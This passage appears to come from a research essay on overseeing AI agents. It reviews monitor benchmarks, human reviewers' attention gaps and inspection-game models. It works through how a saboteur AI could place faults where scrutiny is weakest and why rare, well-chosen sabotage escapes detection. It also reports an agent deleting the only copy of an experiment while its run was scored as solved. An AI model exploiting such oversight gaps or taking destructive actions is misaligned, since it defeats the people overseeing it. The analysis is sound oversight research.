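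For example, suppose that 40 percent of the leaks are absurd, such as a blood group given when the customer asked for a delivery address, and that the rest look exactly like harmless answers. TV is then 0.4. The ideal monitor blocks the absurd answers and approves everything else, so it catches 40 percent of the leaks and approves all the harmless exchanges. Its balanced accuracy is 70 percent (1/2 + 0.4/2). A more capable monitor would do no better with the same records.

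Xu varied the share of absurd leaks from none to all and tested nine models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With no absurd leaks, the models scored about 50 percent, the best possible score. When every leak was absurd, a 20-line program that checked each answer against a list of valid values scored 100 percent. The nine models averaged 60.9 percent, and the best reached 70.

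Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the requested field. Among the seven models in both versions of the test, the average score rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent, closing 61 percent of the gap to a perfect score. When the leaks looked exactly like harmless answers, the instruction made no difference, as the bound requires.

So most of these models could tell a blood group from an address but didn't use that ability until someone told them to check for it. Xu concludes that a lack of capability doesn't explain most of the shortfall. But the original instruction asked only whether the exchange was safe to release, so a model might have noticed the odd value and taken it for a harmless mix-up.

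### What a named check leaves out

Xu also shows why overseers can't easily extend this benefit by naming more checks. To catch leaks that look normal, Xu ran each request a second time with the other customers' data changed. If the answer changed too, it must have depended on that data. Monitors given both runs and a rule for comparing them averaged 90.0 percent. Without the rule they averaged 65.8 percent, and when they had to imagine the second run they were back at 50.4 percent.

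But the results depend on what the monitors are told to compare. When Xu told them to compare only the requested detail, they caught 99.7 percent of the leaks in that detail but 1.4 percent of the leaks in a passing remark elsewhere in the answer. When Xu told them to compare everything, they caught 90.4 percent of the leaks in passing remarks, but also blocked 75.7 percent of the harmless exchanges. The narrow instruction made scrutiny extremely uneven within a few lines of text, where position bias can hardly matter.

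Longer sessions hurt some monitors but not others. Xu gave seven monitors the second run and the comparison rule, and lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Five held steady or improved. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from near-perfect to barely better than chance.

The percentages probably understate what current monitors can do. None of the named models is recent, and their verdicts had to fit into 40 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The monitors were also looking for data leaks, a narrower problem than sabotage. But the bound doesn't depend on the model, so even a stronger monitor would need a second run to catch a leak that looks exactly like a normal answer.

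Xu also describes a fault that nobody planted. For the first version of the test, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand and asked two frontier models whether anything gave away which value was the leak. Both approved all 40 pairs. Each pair looked fine by itself, and the fault became visible only when the pairs were compared with one another. A simple count showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs where such a comparison made sense, so a program could have beaten chance by always blocking the larger value. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings.

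### Finding mistakes in agents' logs

Several groups have tested whether models can find agents' ordinary mistakes in logs of their work. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses 148 logs of agents that did web research or repaired software, in which people marked 841 errors. A model had to identify both the step and the kind of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, did this for only 11 percent of the errors.

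*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same logs. Reading each log in a single pass, the model correctly identified both the step and the kind of error for 22 percent of the errors in the research logs and 4 percent in the software logs. It identified the right step for 55 percent of the errors in the research logs and 21 percent in the software logs.

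The same team also built a system that never loads the whole log. One model searches the log with small queries and proposes claims about what happened, and a separate check compares each claim with its source. This roughly doubled the scores, to 44 percent for step and 10 percent for kind, at about twice the cost.

The system did far better on faults that the team had planted. In 637 pairs of logs, one faulty and one clean, it caught 97 percent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 percent of the clean logs. That result alone would give an overseer too much confidence, because planted faults have exact labels and follow templates, whereas real errors can be vague. The planted faults were also in personal-assistant logs rather than software logs.

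Inconsistent human labels explain some of the low scores on real errors. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, found that people had marked the same kind of malformed command sometimes at the step that wrote it and sometimes at the step that ran it. A model that chose the other step got no credit, even though an engineer would have found the error there.

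Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks and tested the company's own framework, which judges each step separately and also assesses the run as a whole. When GPT-5.4 read whole logs without the framework, people had also marked 29 percent of the steps it flagged in research logs and 7 percent in software logs. With the framework, the same model reached 82 percent on research logs and 86 percent on software logs. These figures measure how often a flag was right. They don't show how many errors the model missed, so they can't be compared with the detection rates of Sanayei and colleagues.

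They still support splitting, though it has the same drawback as in code. In a worked example from Madvil and colleagues, checking individual steps revealed a malformed command that the overall assessment missed. But it did not reveal that the agent kept repeating useless actions and had never retrieved the information it needed.

### Telling that a run failed, and telling where

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six models from 2026 to decide whether a run contained a mistake and, if so, to find the first one. The test has 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps, and people marked the first mistake in every failed run. The best results were 26.8 percent on software runs and 32.3 percent on runs in a computer terminal.

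The table gives results for four of the models on the software runs, in percent. The shares of correct runs flagged are calculated from the precision Rahman and colleagues report.

| Model | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | First mistake named exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 55 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 48 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 34 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 17 | 7 |

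All four monitors have a balanced accuracy between 57 and 64 percent. GPT-5.5 seems far better than Claude Opus 4.6 only if false alarms are ignored. The monitors differ mainly in how readily they flag a run, which a developer can often change with a different prompt.

The models did better when near misses counted as correct. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in 49 percent of the failed software runs, which could save a human investigator much of the search. Requiring the exact step is also a harsh standard, since even the human annotators sometimes disagreed about which step that was.

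Mistakes were harder to find in longer runs. On science tasks with about ten steps per run, the best model identified the first mistake in 63 percent of the failed runs. Rahman and colleagues report that within each field, the models' errors were largest on the longest runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which used a different collection of logs, reports that its own method found the critical step 34 percent of the time on average, and 24 percent of the time on software logs with about 120 steps each. Research from 2026 also found that frontier monitors miss harmful actions more often in very long transcripts than in short ones.

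Training can improve a model's ability to locate mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on labelled software and terminal runs, and it was better at locating the first mistake in such runs than the much larger general models. It could also locate mistakes in science runs, which were not part of its training. The weakness of general models therefore doesn't seem to be fixed, though the study's human labels covered ordinary mistakes, not deliberate concealment.

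### Scores that need no reading

Some of the higher scores in this field mean less than they appear to, but newer methods show real skill on the first large test. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced that test, using failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Its best method named the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the best published step scores on the test's two parts were 28 and 52 percent. It compares these with rules that ignore the text, such as always naming the first or the last step, the best of which scored 12 and 16 percent.

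On several sets of customer-service logs, though, always blaming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time and beat every method that Naagarajan and Streif tried. Most of the agents in these logs had given up, and by convention the label marks the step where they gave up. When the researchers replayed 596 failed runs, they could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66. In those 66 runs, the accuracy of the last-step rule fell nearly to chance.

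An overseer who chooses a monitor by such a test could pick a model that looks only at the end of each log and whose d(x) is close to zero everywhere else. The overseer can guard against this by scoring the last-step rule on the same logs. *RecordRoute* (2026), from November, includes that comparison. On kinds of task that it had not seen in training, its trained locator named the exact step in 82 percent of cases, well ahead of the last-step rule. On logs from agent software that it had not seen, it did so in 49.0 percent of cases, about the same as the rule's 49.4 percent. If a company changes the software that runs its agents, its monitor may become much less accurate without the company noticing.

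### From mistakes to sabotage

Honest mistakes are an imperfect stand-in for sabotage, and they may be easier to find because one mistake tends to lead to another. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 3 percent of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40 percent of those that followed a wrong step. A monitor that misses the first mistake therefore gets more chances to notice a problem. A competent saboteur could take one wrong step and get the rest right, which would leave the monitor only that step to catch.

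Sabotage may also be easier to spot in one respect, because it can require an action that the task didn't call for, and a monitor can check each step for such actions. When Rahman and colleagues audited their runs for safety, they found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the tasks had required. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the automated test scored the run as solved. A search for suspicious keywords missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions, so finding them required reading the whole log.

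## Where do human reviewers lose attention?

Human reviewers also read some parts more carefully than others. In code review, they tend to spend less time on the last files in a change than on the first. People who search images for a living miss a larger share of their targets when targets are rare, and real sabotage would be very rare. Reviewers also have more to review. At one software company, the number of changes per reviewer doubled as developers adopted AI tools, and the share of changes that received a written comment from a person fell by almost half.

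### The last file in the list

Code review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects how well it is reviewed. They first examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which only 26,685 had any comments from human reviewers. Files near the top of the list drew more comments than files near the bottom, after allowing for how much of each file had changed, how many people commented and whether the file was a test.

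Comments measure attention only indirectly. For example, a reviewer may point out a repeated problem only where it first appears, although the researchers found such comments in just 8 of the 100 pull requests they checked. They therefore also ran an experiment in which 106 developers reviewed a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a fault, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the developers. They did not tell the developers about the faults in advance.

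One fault was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the code left out level 2. The other fault was a missing "break", the command that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the UK shipping cost and then doubled it.

| Fault | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
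|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues describe the first row as 64 percent lower odds, where odds are the number of developers who found the fault divided by the number who missed it. The odds were 34/22, or 1.55, when the discount rule was in the first file, and 18/32, or 0.56, when it was in the last. The share of developers who found the fault fell less steeply, from 61 to 36 percent, so they were not 64 percent less likely to find it.

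The drop for the missing break was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that position affects some faults more than others. Fregnan and colleagues think the difference may come from the effort needed to find each fault. Finding the discount fault means comparing the documentation with the code, while a missing break is a familiar pattern that a programmer can spot without fully understanding the program. If this explanation is right, position would matter most for faults that look normal line by line, as competent sabotage would. But the experiment was too small to settle this, because the difference between the two faults could also be due to chance, and the results for the missing break don't exclude an effect as large as the one for the discount rule.

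The developers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. When the researchers showed them the discount fault afterwards, 73 percent denied that its position had influenced whether they found it. An overseer therefore can't learn much about d(x) by asking reviewers where they read carefully.

Some reviewers depart from the order of the file list. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, traced the order of comments in 23,241 pull requests, and in 44.6 percent of them the reviewer went back up the list at least once. Some of these reviewers started with the largest changes, and others with the tests or the files most similar to the pull request's description. Yet the more files they commented on, the more closely they kept to alphabetical order overall, so the list probably still affects how people read a change as large as the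 60-file billing example.

### Do more bugs get through in later files?

If reviewers read the last files less carefully, they should miss more bugs there. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Among files that a later pull request changed again, they counted a missed bug if the next change was a bug fix, which they identified by words such as "fix" or "crash" in the programmers' notes. By this measure, reviewers had missed a bug in 56.7 percent of the files listed first and 61.5 percent of those listed thirtieth.

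The difference is in the expected direction, but the correlation was only 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05 percent of the variation. The measure is also crude. It implies that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of these files, which is hard to believe, and a later fix may concern an older bug or no real bug at all. Position is also confounded with the size of the change, since only a large change has a thirtieth file. Rahman, Codabux and Roy did not control for file complexity, and they present the result as an association rather than a cause. Fregnan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that order affects what reviewers find.

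The results on comments are clearer. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by 8.7 percent. If that rate holds throughout, a file in a 12-file change has 60 percent lower odds of a comment than a file in a 2-file change. Files that later needed a fix had somewhat higher odds of a comment, so reviewers paid them more attention, but not enough to make the fix unnecessary. A comment may concern only naming or style, so reviewers may not have looked for faults even in a file with many comments.

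In an earlier survey by the same team, 64 percent of 1,355 developers were worried or unsure about whether the default order made them miss bugs. Developers seem to acknowledge the risk in general but not to recognize it in a review they have just finished.

### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers' attention also depends on how often there is anything to find. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching simulated baggage images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the images did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe the standard explanation, which combines two causes.

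The first is a stricter threshold for saying that a target is present. Suppose each image gives a reader some level of suspicion, averaging 0 for harmless images and 3 for images with a target, with a normal spread of 1 around each average. The reader reports a target whenever the suspicion passes a threshold. If a share p of the images contain targets, the threshold with the fewest errors overall is

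threshold = 3/2 + (1/3) × ln((1 − p)/p)

When half of the images contain a target, the best threshold is 1.5, and the reader misses 7 percent of the targets. When only 1 percent of the images contain one, the best threshold rises to 3.03, and the reader misses 51 percent. In 10,000 images with 100 targets, a threshold of 1.5 would produce 7 misses and 661 false alarms, while 3.03 would produce 51 misses and 12 false alarms. The reader is equally good at telling images with targets from those without at either threshold, but makes far fewer errors in total at the stricter one. The stricter threshold is sensible if all errors are equally harmful, but not if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

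Experiments fit this account. According to Kunar and colleagues, when targets become rare, people's ability to distinguish them from harmless items (their sensitivity) stays about the same, but their threshold for reporting a target shifts a great deal.

The second cause is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with a target in 10 percent of the displays. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Eye-tracking studies support both causes. People often miss rare targets because they never look directly at them, and when they do look at one, they are more likely to dismiss it.

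The two causes would affect a scrutiny profile differently. A stricter threshold lowers d(x) everywhere, mainly for faults that look only slightly odd. A shorter search lowers it most in the places the reviewer would have reached last. A reviewer who dismissed a fault may also remember it if asked, whereas one who stopped early never saw it.

Recent work disputes how much these causes explain. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early stopping as the explanation for misses in moving displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their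 minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, target rarity added little to most of their predictions.

The title overstates the results. For displays with a target, the best-fitting model had no link between rarity and mind wandering, so mind wandering would not explain the low-prevalence effect. But several other models fitted nearly as well. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has a direct effect. People whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to answer "absent", which matters to anyone who judges a review by the time it took.

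### Radiologists and airport screeners

Even trained reviewers seem to miss targets more often when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to only about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight, so most of the missed cancers were visible to a reader who expected to find some.

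The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, since it should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. False alarms fell from 27 percent in the laboratory to 20 percent in the clinic, as a stricter threshold would predict, but that difference could be chance. Earlier laboratory work by Gur and colleagues found that rarity did not change radiologists' overall ability to tell healthy from diseased cases. A reanalysis then found a shift in their confidence, which also fits a change in threshold.

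*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for US airport security officers. Airport screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019).

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) found that radiologists did not miss rare targets more often than common ones. Ten radiologists looked for three kinds of spot in lung scans. Cancer appeared in 2 percent of the images, a possible early sign of cancer in 8 percent and a harmless air pocket in 40 percent. The radiologists missed 1.5 percent of the cancers, about 6 of 400, and 4.3 percent of the air pockets. They may have done better on the cancers because they knew which spots mattered. Ten novices missed 11.5 percent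 of the cancers and 6.7 percent of the air pockets, but that difference could be due to chance.

The task was easy, because the spots were larger than anything else in the scans and each kind had its own shade. Half of the images contained a target, so the radiologists had no reason to become reluctant to say "present". In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with a similar mix of common and rare targets, participants missed the rare ones more often, though Nakashima and colleagues point out that nobody tested that difference statistically.

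### Does attention fade over time?

Vigilance is the ability to sustain attention over long periods. The evidence that reviewers miss more in the last hour of the day than in the first varies with the task. The classic vigilance experiments used brief signals that a person would miss for good by looking away at the wrong moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts these with screening images, which stay in view until the reader moves on.

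The decline is harder to find when images stay in view. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that it may not occur in clinical mammogram reading, where readers have a strong reason to care. In a study by Nakashima and colleagues, radiologists each judged 2,000 scans in four sessions. They missed 3.5 percent of the targets in the first session and 3.2 percent in the last.

A short session may not tire people, even in a task with brief signals. Peltier and Becker showed their students 410 letters, one at a time, over about 15 minutes, and asked them to press a button whenever an X followed an A. On average, the students did slightly better in the last quarter than in the first. Those who best sustained their performance over the 15 minutes also tended to find more rare targets in the search task.

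A pull request stays on the screen, so reviewing one is more like reading a mammogram than watching a stream of letters. Watching an agent's actions scroll past in real time is much closer to the classic experiments, so an engineer doing that is probably more likely to lose attention. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, attention fell within a single review, but fatigue is only one possible reason. The developers may also have run short of working memory or decided that they had seen enough.

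### From X-ray images to code

All the evidence on rare targets comes from visual search, so it is an inference that people who review code or agents' logs would also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. The threshold argument gives some reason to believe this, because it applies to any judgment in which suspicion comes in degrees. Researchers have also found the effect in a wide range of searches, including those for letters, skin lesions and road hazards.

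There are also reasons to doubt that the findings on screeners apply to code reviewers. A reviewer spends minutes on a change rather than seconds, and has to work out what the code does instead of recognizing an object. Ordinary bugs are also common, so reviewers may never come to expect, as screeners do, that there is nothing to find. Sabotage would then be like the rare cancers among the common air pockets in Nakashima and colleagues' scans. But those radiologists were told to look for cancer, whereas a reviewer looking for bugs may not be looking for sabotage and may mistake it for an ordinary bug.

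A direct test would have developers review the same faulty changes mixed in with either many or few other faulty ones. Fregnan and colleagues put two faults in every change, so their experiment can't show how the share of faulty changes affects what reviewers catch. A proper test would also take a lot of time. If 1 percent of the changes were faulty, 50 faulty changes would require 5,000 reviews, or more than 800 hours at ten minutes each.

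Sabotage would probably be much rarer than 1 percent. If one change in 10,000 contained sabotage, an engineer who reviewed 50 changes a month would encounter a case about once in 17 years. That engineer would get almost no practice at spotting it, and if the sabotage worked as intended, nobody would tell the engineer that they had missed it.

### More changes for each reviewer

Reviewers must also spread their attention over more code. The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company whose head of technology had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as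 many changes to handle. The median change also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. The flat number of commented reviews suggests that people had little extra time for close review, although they may have read some changes carefully before approving them without comment.

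This was one company, unusually keen on AI, and results elsewhere are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the human review rate was below 30 percent.

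*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI on open-source projects, reviewers gave quicker approval and less scrutiny to the people who knew the code least than to core members. Most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25 percent of developers said they used AI to prioritize their attention between code changes.

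### What reverts can show

He and colleagues also checked whether quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, usually because they had caused trouble, did not rise, and neither did the rate of follow-up fixes. This is good evidence that the company was not merging large amounts of obviously broken code. Perhaps the AI-written changes were no worse than the old ones, or the automated reviewers and tests made up for the reduced human review. But because the volume of changes tripled, the same share still means roughly three times as many reverts.

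A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. Counting reverts therefore misses faults nobody has noticed, and the most recent changes in the study had had little time to cause trouble. Revert counts are especially likely to miss sabotage, because a saboteur would try to avoid the visible failures that lead to reverts.

Rare harmful changes would also barely affect the revert rate. If someone had planted 100 of them among the company's 196,212 pull requests and developers had found and reverted every one, the overall rate would have risen by only 0.05 percentage points. It would not have changed if developers had found none.

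## Why is an average detection rate the wrong number?

An overseer can catch 89 percent of honest mistakes but only 35 percent of sabotage, even if the two are equally hard to spot. Honest mistakes can occur anywhere, so the average detection rate predicts how many of them the overseer will catch. A saboteur who knows how scrutiny varies will act where it is weakest. How much damage this does depends on how many faults the harm requires and where the overseer puts any extra checks. It also depends on whether those under inspection respond to gaps, and there is good evidence that polluters, drivers and taxpayers do.

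### One weak part in ten

Suppose an agent writes a report with nine chapters and an appendix of data tables, all equally long. The overseer catches a fault with probability 0.95 in any chapter and 0.35 in the appendix. An honest mistake is equally likely to fall in any of the ten parts, so the chance of catching it is

(9 × 0.95 + 0.35) / 10 = 0.89.

A saboteur who knows the profile puts the fault in the appendix. The fault then survives 65 percent of the time instead of 11 percent, even though the overseer works exactly as before.

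The saboteur can benefit without being certain where oversight is weakest. If it picks the appendix with probability q and otherwise picks a chapter, the overseer catches the fault with probability 0.95 − 0.6q. A blind guess (q = 0.1) gives the same 89 percent as before. The detection rate falls to 65 percent if the saboteur picks the appendix half the time, and to 47 percent if it does so four times in five.

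An overseer who tries to raise the average can also put effort in the wrong place. Improving detection in all nine chapters from 95 to 99 percent raises the average by 3.6 points, and so does improving it in the appendix from 35 to 71 percent. If the saboteur uses the appendix, only the second improvement helps, and it doubles the chance of catching them.

### Harm that takes several faults

Some harm requires more than one fault. If a saboteur has to plant five in the appendix, and the overseer catches or misses each one independently, the chance of catching at least one is

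1 − 0.65⁵ = 0.88.

That is almost back to the average for random mistakes, so a plan with many steps loses most of the advantage of knowing the profile.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the overseer skips the appendix 65 percent of the time and reads it perfectly otherwise. The chance of catching a single fault is 35 percent, and so is the chance of catching at least one of five, because the overseer catches either all of them or none. When there are several faults, an overseer who misses some at random is therefore much safer than one who sometimes skips the whole appendix, even if both have the same average detection rate.

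The calculation also assumes that one catch ruins the plan. Suppose instead that the overseer corrects only the faults it finds and approves the rest, and that a single surviving fault is enough to do the harm. Then planting five faults helps the saboteur, because the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.35⁵, or 99.5 percent. So an overseer that finds something that looks deliberate should reread everything else, including the parts it has already passed.

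### Random or targeted checks?

Now suppose the overseer can afford two extra checks per report. Each covers one part thoroughly and catches 95 percent of the faults there. If the overseer draws two of the ten parts at random, the appendix gets an extra check one time in five, and the chance of catching a fault there rises to

1 − 0.65 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.47.

If the overseer always uses one of the checks on the appendix, the chance of catching sabotage there rises to 1 − 0.65 × 0.05, or 97 percent. The saboteur's best option is then a chapter, where the overseer catches at least 95 percent of sabotage. Targeting is clearly better here, even if the saboteur knows the plan, because no weak part remains.

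But the overseer has to know which part is weak. If it wrongly believes that two of the chapters are the problem and always sends both checks there, the detection rate for the appendix stays at 35 percent, which is worse than if it had assigned the checks at random.

Targeting can also fail when there are more weak parts than checks. Suppose three parts are at 35 percent. Any fixed plan for two checks leaves one of them uncovered, and a saboteur who learns the plan will use that one. If the overseer instead draws two of the three at random each time, each gets a check two times in three, and the chance of catching a fault in any of them is

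1 − 0.65 × (1 − 2/3 × 0.95) = 0.76.

Even if the saboteur knows exactly how the overseer makes the draw, it can't find a part where the chance of detection is below 76 percent, as long as the result stays secret.

This is the minimax idea from game theory, which is to choose the plan that leaves an opponent's best option as poor as possible. A well-informed saboteur escapes 65 percent of the time under the fixed plan and 24 percent under the random one. Randomness is useful only among the weak parts, since spreading two checks randomly across all ten parts would bring the detection rate in each weak part to just 47 percent.

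An overseer that knows its weak parts and has enough checks for all of them should check them every time. Random checks are better when it doesn't know its weak parts, or when it can't cover them all and a saboteur could learn which ones it covers.

### When does cheating stop paying?

Checking is meant to catch sabotage and to discourage it, and the theory of inspection games covers both purposes. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone who has a reason to break a rule is following it. The theory grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

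Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the condition under which breaking the rule doesn't pay. Say a saboteur gains b if the fault survives and loses c if the overseer catches it, while honest work counts as zero. If d is the chance of detection, sabotage brings on average

(1 − d) × b − d × c,

and this is zero or less when

d ≥ b / (b + c).

If the penalty equals the gain, the overseer has to catch at least half of the faults to deter sabotage. The overseer in the example catches 89 percent on average, but it has to catch at least half everywhere the saboteur can act, and in the appendix it catches fewer. The table shows how large the penalty must be to deter a saboteur who knows where detection is weakest.

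| Extra checks | Faults caught in the weakest part | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 1.86 |
| Two, spread over all ten parts | 47% | 1.11 |
| One, always on the appendix | 95% | 0.05 |

An overseer who used the average detection rate in the formula would set the penalty at 0.12 times the gain, which is a fifteenth of the penalty needed without extra checks.

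The gain from sabotage can also differ from place to place. If the gain from a fault in the appendix were only a tenth of the penalty for being caught, catching 9 percent of the faults there would be enough to deter sabotage. Uneven scrutiny is therefore acceptable if the weakly checked places are also those where little can go wrong. In arms control work that Avenhaus cites, the inspector has to make more effort where violations are more profitable, and violations are also concentrated there.

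Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, that means checking one trip in twenty. In the model's equilibrium, some passengers still dodge, and their fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. In 1997, however, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was a lack of randomness, because habitual dodgers often recognized the inspectors before being checked. Inspections could therefore be frequent enough on average but still too rare for habitual dodgers.

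False alarms make deterrence harder because they make honest work cost something too. If honest work triggers a false alarm with probability a, and each false alarm costs the inspected party h, the condition becomes

d ≥ (b + a × h) / (b + c).

False alarms also discourage inspection. Inspecting an honest party produces nothing else, so an inspector who expects honesty would rather not inspect, and a party who expects no inspection would rather cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can break this cycle by always inspecting and credibly announcing in advance how strict the inspections will be. This is compatible with the secrecy that random checks require, because an overseer can publish how often and how strictly it checks without revealing which parts it has selected.

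Arms control officials have objected that this kind of analysis treats states that signed a treaty as likely cheats. Avenhaus replies that to show honesty is a party's best choice, you have to work out what it could expect from cheating. The same reply answers the objection that it is unfair to analyse a well-behaved model as a possible saboteur.

### Does a penalty mean anything to a model?

In the formula, c must be something the saboteur wants to avoid, such as a fine for a passenger. A developer who catches a model sabotaging its work can discard the work, retrain the model or withdraw it, but these are penalties only if they would frustrate the model's aims. If the model has no aims beyond the current task, c may be close to zero, and the required detection rate is then close to 100 percent. No realistic overseer could deter such a model. Checking would still be worthwhile, because a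 fault that the overseer catches and removes does no harm.

A model with lasting aims has more to lose, because if an overseer exposed it once, the developer could retrain or replace every copy and end all its later chances. The condition might then hold even when d is 35 percent. But such a model could wait for a place where d is lower, or for a gain large enough to justify the risk.

A clean record is good evidence against careless, frequent sabotage but weak evidence against rare, well-chosen sabotage. If a model planted a fault in the appendix in each of 1,000 jobs, the overseer would catch about 350 of the faults, and the model's developer would know within days. If the model did so in only one of the 1,000 jobs, the overseer would most likely never find out.

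Unlike a penalty, a low score during training changes the model directly, whether or not the model wants to avoid it, so how uneven checking affects training has to be worked out separately.

### Polluters who knew the calendar

Many air quality monitors in the United States run only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellite measurements of airborne particles around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. The air was 1.6 percent dirtier on unmonitored days.

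An innocent cause is unlikely to follow a six-day cycle, and Zou's comparisons make one even less likely. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day monitor closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the dates it would have measured. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days, not moving them to the days in between.

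The average gap of 1.6 percent is misleading. The gap was more than 7 percent after a month in which a county's readings exceeded the annual limit, and about zero when recent air had been good. The ability to respond seems to have mattered as well as the incentive. Large gaps were more common in counties with a lot of wood product manufacturing, an industry whose plants run at about 60 percent of capacity and can easily shift production. Shifting production would be much harder for coal power plants, which often run around the clock.

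Local governments may have helped, since they also suffer when a county breaks the limit. They were 10 percent more likely to issue warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on monitored days. But the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings.

Zou sees practical problems with the obvious remedy, a random schedule. Staff have to collect filters by hand and send them to a laboratory, so they need the dates in advance, and local governments that know the dates might share them with polluters. Checking more often may be easier. Around monitors that ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and could have been chance, though Zou did find a response at those far from any daily monitor. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a daily site costs about $41,000 a year and a site on the six-day schedule about $21,000.

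### Drivers who found the checkpoint

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations kept their drunk-driving checkpoint at the best location, while others rotated it among three. Rotation reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent. The fixed checkpoints had no significant effect.

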